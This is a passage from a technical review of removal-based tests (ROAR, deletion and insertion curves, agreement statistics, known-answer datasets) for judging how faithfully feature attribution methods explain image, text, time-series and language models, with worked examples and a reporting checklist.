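| Attention weights | 36.5 | – | 29.8 | – | 77.7 | – |
| Gradient | 18.7 | 50.7 | 3.1 | 25.4 | 73.0 | 34.0 |
| Gradient times input | −10.7 | 41.0 | 28.4 | 16.9 | 53.9 | 22.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | −13.9 | 56.7 | 32.5 | 35.1 | 25.9 | −27.9 |

No attribution method is best for every model and task. On SNLI, Integrated Gradients is worse than random for the LSTM but the best method for RoBERTa. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, so testers have to measure it for each combination.

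The ranking of methods can depend on the step size even for a single model and dataset. For the LSTM on IMDB, Integrated Gradients has the highest score in the table, but it was the worst of the four methods when the first ten tokens were masked one at a time.

Recursive ROAR can still leak the class, partly because Madsen and colleagues computed attributions for the true label. If "bad" is masked only in negative reviews, any "bad" that remains suggests a positive review. The next round of masking can reduce this leak by masking "bad" in the positive reviews too. RoBERTa's accuracy on bAbI-3 rose slightly when 60% of the tokens were masked, which shouldn't happen if masking only removes information.

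### Models that accept masked text

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoid retraining by masking tokens when they first fine-tune RoBERTa. They leave half of each batch intact and mask a random share of the tokens, from 0% to 100%, in each of the other examples. This extends the masked training of Hase and colleagues, which used four fixed masking levels.

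Performance on intact text didn't fall across 16 datasets, although training took up to about twice as many passes through the data and was sometimes unstable on the bAbI tasks. The tester then runs the recursive procedure on this one model, recomputing the attribution after each round of masking.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar also checked whether the masked texts were in-distribution for the model by comparing its internal activations on them with those on randomly masked text. The specially trained models passed in almost every case, while ordinary ones often failed. Passing doesn't prove that an input is in-distribution, but few removal tests include any such check.

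On SST-2, ranking by the magnitude of Integrated Gradients scored 45% on Madsen, Reddy and Chandar's test, compared with 33% on Recursive ROAR. They say their approach "drastically outperforms" the older one, but a higher score doesn't mean a test is more accurate, and the two tests used different models. Beam search scored highest on the newer test, at 187%, but it searches for the masking order that scores highest on that test.

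Scores can exceed 100% because deleting only the words that support a label leaves the words against it, which can push the model to the wrong answer. This also explains why signed Integrated Gradients (106%) did much better than the version that ranks by magnitude. Ignoring the sign helped in ROAR on images, where the model is retrained and can learn to use the remaining evidence against a label as a clue for it. Without retraining, that evidence still counts against the label.

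### Large language models

Retraining a large language model for every method and removal ratio is impractical. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that ROAR and keep-and-retrain gave the same ranking as its other tests, with its own method first. It omits the results, so readers can't judge how strong this evidence is.

Telling the model that words are missing requires no training. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) adds a sentence to its prompts saying that the text can contain redacted words. A tester would still have to check that the model treats the redaction marker as a gap and not as a clue about the missing words, since people usually redact sensitive material.

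*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) studies a different problem: some tests remove more text for one attribution method than for another. It starts from Zhao and Shan's 2024 test, which treats attribution scores as probabilities. A word with a score of 0.8 stays in the input 80% of the time, and otherwise zeros replace the numbers that represent it in the model. The test then measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change. Keeping high-scoring words should change them little, and removing those words should change them a lot.

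A method whose attribution scores are high on average keeps more words, so it looks better at finding the words that suffice. On IMDB reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 words on average, while the value zeroing method kept eight. The random scores outperformed six of the seven attribution methods.

Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average over the $m$ words equals a target $\pi$:

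$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04 keep 0.88 words on average. Raising them to the power $\alpha = ½$ gives 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, which keep 1.6 of the four words on average, so $\pi$ is 0.4. The words' ranking by score stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and compute the area under the curve.

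They compared eight methods and a random control on two sets of film reviews, a set of yes/no questions called BoolQ and two text-generation tasks. These are the average areas, and higher is better in every column:

| Method | Llama, keeping | Llama, removing | Mistral, keeping | Mistral, removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.460 | 0.517 |
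| Gradient times input | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| Gradient | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.490 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
| Attention weights | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Value zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.463 | 0.516 |
| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.761 | 0.419 | 0.502 |
| Random | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |

Every attribution method scores better than random when the test keeps the words ranked most important. When the test removes those words instead, three methods score worse than random on Llama, and all methods score within 0.03 of random on Mistral.

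Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, comes first in both removal columns, but this is weak evidence that it is the most faithful. Its lead on Llama comes from BoolQ, where the scores are far larger than on the other datasets. Without BoolQ, value zeroing and attention weights lead, and Grad-ELLM is fourth. Huang and Chan also used Grad-ELLM's scores on this test to choose how many layers it combines for each dataset and model, while most of the other methods ran with default settings.

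The ranking also changes when the model's attention pattern is held fixed, so that removing a word affects only the content the model reads. Grad-ELLM then falls from first to seventh in the removal test on Llama.

Huang and Chan also ran ordinary deletion and insertion tests in steps of 5% of the tokens, measuring how often the predicted label changed (the flip probability). On Llama, value zeroing had the best deletion score (0.286, compared with 0.231 for random), but it computes attributions much as a deletion test does, by zeroing words and measuring the effect. Grad-ELLM came seventh on insertion, though Huang and Chan suggest that the insertion scores are too close together to rank the methods reliably.

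Other tests don't need the correction because they remove the same number of tokens for every method. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the gap between the two removal orders as its score on 350 questions about short passages, and random rankings score close to zero, as they should. In the same paper, AtMan, which alters the model's attention, was much better than attention rollout at locating the answer in the passage (0.315 against 0.147) but did worse on the removal test (0.055 against 0.082). The two measures needn't agree, because locating the answer is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness.

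### Time series

Replacing a value is easier in a time series, such as a patient's heart rate, because the values are numbers that can be averaged. Researchers can also plant a signal at a known place, as Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) did in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, using artificial series with 50 measurements at each of 50 time steps. They replaced deleted values with new draws from the distribution that generated the background, which should keep the altered series similar to the training data.

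Even so, the methods that lowered accuracy fastest were usually the worst at finding the planted values. This could be partly because Ismail and colleagues deleted values until they had removed a set share of the total attribution. A diffuse map loses more values than a concentrated one at the same share, which is similar to the problem Huang and Chan found in text.

In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) deleted a fixed number of time steps instead and found a similar disagreement. Both classes contained the same pattern, but it was stronger or longer in class 1. Attributions were better for class 1 in seven of eight datasets when judged by the location of the pattern, but better for class 0 in six of eight when judged by the gap between removal orders. For individual series, the average rank correlation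 between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

The removal test may still be right, because a network may use only part of the pattern. Baer and colleagues note that attributions for a sudden shift in level often focus on the moment of change. The difference between classes could also come from a default prediction. If a network assigns any heavily altered series to class 1, deleting values barely lowers its confidence in that class, however good the attribution is. Testing a series made only of replacement values would show whether this happens.

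Contributions with opposite signs can also cancel in these tests. If two readings contribute +3 and −3 to the output, deleting both changes nothing, so an attribution that correctly ranks both as important gets no credit. To avoid this, Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) delete points one at a time in *TIMING* and add up the absolute changes, which gives 6 in this example. On hospital data, deleting the top 10% of points by signed Integrated Gradients left 85.5% of predictions unchanged, compared with 97.4% when they ranked points by magnitude. Under the cumulative score, ranking by magnitude did better (0.342 against 0.248). But any deletion order that makes the output swing back and forth also scores well, even if the swings are caused by unfamiliar inputs.

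### Which image problems carry over

Unfamiliar inputs, redundancy, class leakage and the treatment of negative scores affect removal tests on all three kinds of data. Attribution methods that resemble the test also have an advantage in text, as value zeroing shows.

On images, compact masks have an advantage over scattered ones largely because neighbouring pixels are alike. Neighbouring words aren't alike in this way. For example, a missing "great" can't be recovered by averaging the "is" before it and the full stop after it. So there is no reason to expect blurring an attribution over neighbouring words to improve its score as it does on images.

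The pattern of deletions can still matter in text, because grammar and context make some gaps easy to fill. Most readers could restore the missing word in "thank □ very much", but not a missing sentence. A random control would account for this if it deleted runs of words of the same lengths as those selected by the attribution.

Time series differ in how easily a network can fill in removed values. A heart rate measured every second changes little from one reading to the next, so a network can interpolate across scattered gaps much as it does in a photograph. The background noise in Baer and colleagues' series is independent at every step, so interpolation loses most of its benefit.

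## Checking a benchmark before trusting its ranking

Before using a removal test to compare attribution methods, a tester should check the test itself. The easiest check, which needs no new data, is to rerun the test on other images, with other settings or with another score, and see whether the methods still rank in the same order.

### Agreement between images

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed a statistic that psychologists use to measure whether several raters agree. They treated each image as a rater that ranks the attribution methods, and calculated Krippendorff's alpha:

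$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random.

They tested four attribution methods and an edge detector on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using one convolutional network. The highest alpha was 0.48, when they deleted the 100 most relevant pixels and replaced them with the mean colour. Values below 0.65 are often considered unreliable. Without the edge detector, which consistently did badly on this test, alpha fell to 0.37, and with random colours as the fill it was 0.13.

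A low alpha is less damaging than it sounds. Suppose there are only two methods, and the better one wins on a share $p$ of a large number of images. Alpha is then

$$\alpha = 1 - 4p(1-p) = (2p-1)^2$$

If the better method wins on 60% of the images, alpha is only 0.04. But with 1,000 images, 60% is more than six standard errors above an even split, so there is little doubt about which method wins more often. To reach an alpha of 0.65, it would have to win on 90% of the images. A benchmark with a low alpha can therefore still be used to compare methods on average, but not to decide which map to trust for a particular image. The methods' relative quality may also vary from image to image, in which case even a perfect benchmark would have a low alpha.

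The rankings differed more seriously between the two removal orders. Gradient times input and SHAP did best when the most relevant pixels were removed first, but worse than random when the least relevant were removed first. The edge detector was one of the two best methods in the second order, although it doesn't use the network. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that this is because it gives low scores to large blocks of uniform colour, and replacing those with the mean colour removes little information.

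They also trace part of the problem to negative scores. The network was more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so deleting evidence against the class could hardly raise its confidence. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was 80% or less, the signed methods did beat random deletion.

Later work has reused the statistic. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) combines it with rank correlations between metrics, which help identify metrics that measure the same thing. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes training changes to raise alpha. These changes may help people who are about to train a network, but they don't make the benchmark more reliable for an existing one.

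### Agreement between networks and datasets

Duan and colleagues ran the largest of these agreement studies, covering 26 combinations of network, dataset and removal order. Using three networks and three datasets, they measured how well the rankings of eight attribution methods agreed when only one thing changed. They called a rank correlation above 0.8 strong.

| What changed | Comparisons with strong agreement |
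|---|---|
| Network | 2 of 18 |
| Dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Removal order | 0 of 9 |

Guided backpropagation did very well with a VGG-19 network on ImageNet but came third from last with the same type of network on Food-101.

Rankings were much more stable during the training of a single network. For a ResNet-18 that classifies satellite images, the ranking after 200 passes through the data was almost the same as after 100 or 150. This suggests that the disagreements in the table are not just noise. They could arise because different methods suit different networks or because the test's biases vary with the network and the data, but agreement studies can't show which.

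Duan and colleagues combine all 26 rankings into one leaderboard. For each pair of methods, they take the share $P$ of cases in which the first beats the second, convert it to log odds, and look for scores $\kappa$ whose differences match:

$$\kappa_1 - \kappa_2 = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Gradient times input came first with 2.32 and Integrated Gradients second with 2.07. This lead of 0.25 is very small, since it means that gradient times input would beat Integrated Gradients in about 56% of cases. DeepLIFT came third with 1.08, and the other five methods had negative scores.

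They expect the bias from removing pixels to matter less as the test cases become more varied. Averaging over varied cases can cancel biases that favour different methods in different cases, but it can't remove a bias that favours the same method every time. The top three methods all use the pixel's own value as well as the gradient, and deletion tests with a matching fill favour such methods regardless of the network.

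### Data with known answers

A benchmark can give the same wrong ranking every time, so the next check needs data where the right answer is known. Arras and colleagues built such a dataset, CLEVR-XAI, from computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes on a grey surface. A network answers questions about each picture, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Arras and colleagues rendered every scene a second time, with the lights off and a unique colour for each object, to identify which pixels belong to which object.

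The dataset has 10,000 pictures, with 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 complex ones. The complex questions have no single correct set of relevant pixels. If a question asks how many objects are the same size as the sphere, the relevant pixels could cover only the sphere, or the sphere and every object of that size. Arras and colleagues therefore provide several masks for each complex question, based on different assumptions.

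They use two measures. Mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that falls on the target object. For a target of $K$ pixels, rank accuracy is the share of the $K$ highest-scoring pixels that lie on it:

$$\text{rank accuracy} = \frac{|\text{top } K \text{ pixels} \cap \text{target}|}{K}$$

If the target covers 2% of the picture, a random ranking scores about 0.02.

These measures evaluate attributions directly, but the same data can test a removal benchmark. Each picture has about four simple questions, so for a given question a tester can make a correct map, which marks the object it asks about, and a false map, which marks the object another question asks about. Both maps have the shape of a real object, and deleting the same number of pixels from each makes the comparison fairer. The benchmark fails if it doesn't usually score the correct map higher. Noisy versions of the correct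 map, like those Zheng and colleagues used to check F-Fidelity, would add intermediate levels of quality.

Deleting the whole object complicates this check, even if the fill looks perfectly natural. In both training and testing, every question about an object's material concerns an object in the picture, so the network has never had to give the material of a cyan sphere that isn't there.

Removal tests have failed such checks before, for instance on the artificial time series that Ismail and colleagues built.

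A benchmark that passes on CLEVR-XAI may still fail on photographs. The grey background in CLEVR-XAI carries no information about the answer, whereas image classifiers often rely on the background of a photograph. Arras and colleagues mention networks that miss a cow on a beach or detect a flock of sheep in an empty green landscape. An outline of the cow therefore doesn't reliably mark the evidence a classifier used. Photographs also contain more redundant evidence, spread over more of the image.

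Even on CLEVR-XAI, the masks show where the answer is, which may not be exactly what the network uses. If the network recognises metal from one bright reflection, a faithful map would mark only that reflection and could score low on rank accuracy.

Testers can plant cues in photographs too, such as a small sticker that a network is trained to label "boxer" wherever it appears. The correct attribution is then known, and the rest of the image is still natural. But a sticker covers one small area, so a benchmark that works for stickers may still fail for cues that are spread out, such as fur or grass.

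### Searching for the highest possible score

Another way to check a benchmark is to look for the ranking that scores best and see whether it makes sense as an explanation. Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, did this by dividing each photograph into 49 patches and searching for the best order in which to delete them. There are about 6 × 10<sup>62</sup> possible orders, so they used simulated annealing, which repeatedly swaps two patches, keeps the swap if it improves the score, and sometimes keeps a worse one to avoid getting stuck.

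Each order's score was the gap between the two removal orders. On a ResNet-18 with zeros as the fill, the search scored 31.7, while the best attribution method, Grad-CAM, scored 16.2. The search also beat all eight attribution methods on five other networks and with two other fills.

The best order depended on which test the search optimised. When Wang and Wang optimised only the most-relevant-first test, the resulting order did very badly on the least-relevant-first test, because deleting the patches it ranked as least important also lowered the network's confidence quickly. Orders optimised for the least-relevant-first test did well on both. With small patches, the most-relevant-first maps also became noisy, probably because the search had found patterns of holes that disrupt the network's predictions. Wang and Wang therefore recommend deleting patches instead of pixels and using the gap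 between the two orders, or least relevant first if only one order is possible.

They call their optimised orders the "principled explanation" for the deletion metric, because nothing else describes the effect of deletion as well. But they ask whether this is the explanation people want. An order that scores best by confusing the network gives some information about how the network reacts to missing regions, but little about why it recognised the original photograph.

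For a coarse grid, the exact optimum is easier to find than Wang and Wang suggest. They tested their search on 16 patches and treated the true optimum as out of reach, because there are 16! orders, or about 21 trillion. But the model's output depends only on which patches are missing, not on the order in which they were deleted. If $V(S)$ is the smallest possible sum of outputs along the way to deleting the set $S$, then

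$$V(S) = f(x \text{ without } S) + \min_{i \in S} V(S \setminus \{i\})$$

and $V(\varnothing) = f(x)$. A tester needs to run the model once for each of the $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ sets, which is only about 30% more than a pixel-by-pixel deletion curve takes for one image. This gives the best possible score, which is otherwise unknown on a real network. The tester can then report how far each method gets from random to perfect.

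### Training attributions on the score

Møller and colleagues deliberately optimise the score. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to produce attribution maps from the original network's internal activations. Each training step picks a random number $k$, keeps the $k$ pixels that the map ranks highest, and fills the rest with zeros, blur or noise. The second network learns to keep the original network's confidence high on the resulting images.

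On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, Ra-NEM's insertion area minus its deletion area averaged 0.494. The next-best method, IBA, averaged 0.455, but over only the three convolutional networks. Ra-NEM came first on three networks and fifth on VGG16.

They defend maximising these curves directly as more principled than using methods that only happen to score well, because the curves are already the accepted measure of faithfulness. They reduce the risk of overfitting to one version of the test by training with three fills and a random $k$. They also report that Ra-NEM does well on other tests.

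Those other tests are weaker support than they seem. One is another removal test, which measures how many pixels must be deleted before the prediction changes and uses one of the fills from training. Another checks that the maps change when the original network's weights are randomised. Ra-NEM would almost certainly pass this test whether or not its maps are faithful, because it takes that network's activations as input. A third shows that the maps are stable under small changes to the image, but poor maps can also be stable.

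Changing the fill (the values that replace removed pixels) gives more useful evidence. On the ConvNeXt network, Ra-NEM beat RISE by 0.20 with zeros, 0.16 with noise and 0.06 with blur. The ranking stays the same, but the lead depends heavily on the fill, and Ra-NEM was trained with all three fills. A fill not used in its training, such as noisy linear imputation, would be a fairer test.

### High scores from a different computation

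Optimised maps can also score well by making the network reach the same answer in a different way, which Zhang and McMillan call pathway rerouting in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*. For each image, they optimised masks at five levels, from keeping 90% of the image to keeping 10%, and averaged the masks into one map.

To find out whether the network still relied on the same internal features, they switched off channels in its last feature block one at a time, always choosing the channel whose loss most reduced confidence on the original image, until that confidence had halved. They then reran the insertion test with those channels off. If the network uses the same features for the retained pixels as for the original image, the insertion score should fall a lot.

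These are their results for a ResNet-50 on 3,000 ImageNet photographs:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion score left with channels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 43% |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 38% |
| Optimised maps | 0.849 | 0.207 | 82% |
| Optimised maps with a constraint | 0.590 | 0.121 | 42% |

The optimised maps have by far the best insertion score, but most of that score doesn't depend on the features that supported the original prediction. Switching off the same number of random channels left about 99.5% of every method's score, so the drop for the other methods comes from losing important channels.

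A second check applied the same kind of optimisation to a completely black image. It made the ResNet-50 predict a chosen class in 97% of cases, presumably because the shape of the mask can itself form a pattern that the network recognises.

The constraint in the last row blocks any optimisation step that would push the network's activations further from their values on the original image. It removes most of the rerouting, and the insertion score is still slightly better than Grad-CAM's.

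Combining insertion with deletion would not have caught the problem. The optimised maps have a poor deletion score, but they still beat Grad-CAM on insertion area minus deletion area, by 0.64 to 0.42. This weakens the argument by Møller and colleagues that using both curves makes optimisation safer. Ra-NEM may still be less prone to rerouting, because it learns from many images and can't search for a special mask for each one. Running the channel test on its maps would show whether it is.

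The channel test has limits too. Every insertion step changes the network's activations somewhat, and Zhang and McMillan don't say how much change is too much. On a vision transformer, a similar test using patches instead of channels left 45% of the score for the optimised maps and 47% for AttnLRP, an ordinary attribution method, so it didn't separate them. The black-image test did expose the optimised maps on that network, so it is worth running both.

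### Is the curve a definition or a proxy?

Møller and colleagues openly assume that a faithful attribution is, by definition, one with a good curve. Under that assumption, training on the curve is legitimate, and Ra-NEM's maps are more faithful than RISE's wherever they score higher. But if the curve is only a proxy for whether a map shows what the network used, training on it makes the score less informative, because training can raise a map's score by exploiting flaws in the test.

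Treating the curve as a proxy for faithfulness is more convincing than treating it as the definition. If the curve defines faithfulness, each choice of fill, step size and output gives a different definition. The optimised maps in the table would also count as the most faithful on insertion, even though they keep most of their score without the features behind the original prediction.

Optimised maps can still be useful, since they work well for the narrower task of finding which pixels keep the network's confidence high when a particular fill replaces the rest. But a method's score on the metric it was trained or tuned on shouldn't count as evidence that it explains the network better than its competitors.

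### Choosing settings to pick a winner

An evaluator can also influence the result without changing any attribution. Wickstrøm and colleagues searched 18 combinations of three fills, three step sizes and rescaling the scores or not. All of these settings are common in published work.

On chest X-rays, they could make LRP, the gradient or KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP) come first. But the gradient and KernelSHAP beat each other by at most 0.4 points, on scores near 20, so those two wins are close to ties. On handwritten digits, they could make LRP come first, but not KernelSHAP. On ImageNet, the gradient came first in every combination the search selected, but its average rank over all 18 was the worst of the three. It must therefore often have ranked lower under other settings or on individual images.

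They also report that LRP's score on the digits improved from 25.2 to 7.9, where lower is better. Part of this drop is probably an artifact of the step size. The scores seem to be sums over the deletion steps, so doubling the step size halves the number of steps and would roughly halve the score even if the curve stayed the same. Dividing the score by the number of steps avoids this.

This flexibility can affect a ranking even when researchers act in good faith. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each setting is equally likely to favour either one. A researcher who tries three independent settings has an 87.5% chance of finding at least one where their preferred method wins. Real settings are correlated, which lowers the chance, but researchers can easily try more than three.

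### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for papers that use attributions, because a heatmap's meaning is clear only when its assumptions are stated. Removal scores also need their assumptions stated, especially the rule for replacing removed inputs, since changing that rule reordered the more than 15 methods in *Back to the Baseline*.

As an example, here is what a comparison of Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM on an existing ResNet-50 could report:

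| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model and output | The original network; the logit of the predicted class, divided by its starting value |
| Replacement rules | Mean colour, and noisy linear imputation with noise of 0.1; Integrated Gradients uses a black reference input, so neither fill matches it |
| Removal orders | Most and least relevant first, reported separately and then as a gap |
| Signed or magnitude ranking | Both for Integrated Gradients; Grad-CAM has no negative scores |
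| Steps | 1% of the pixels at a time, from 0% to 100%; areas divided by the number of steps |
| Random controls | For each method, its own masks borrowed from other images and shifted |
| Mask smoothness | Total variation of each method's masks at 10%, 30% and 50% removal |
| Known answers | Share of CLEVR-XAI questions on which the same test, run on a network trained for them, prefers the correct map to the false one |
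| Tuning | Which methods used removal scores for training or tuning, and on which images |
| Repeats and spread | 1,000 images and three networks trained from different random starts; the average difference between the methods with a 95% interval, and the share of images on which each method wins |

For a test that retrains, the repeats should also include several retrained networks for each removal ratio.

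The last row needs both numbers because they can give very different impressions. Suppose Grad-CAM's gap is larger than that of Integrated Gradients by 0.04 on average across the 1,000 images, with a standard deviation of 0.30. The 95% interval for the mean difference runs from about 0.02 to 0.06, so Grad-CAM is better on average for this network and these settings. But if the differences follow a normal distribution, Grad-CAM has the larger gap on only about 55% of the images.
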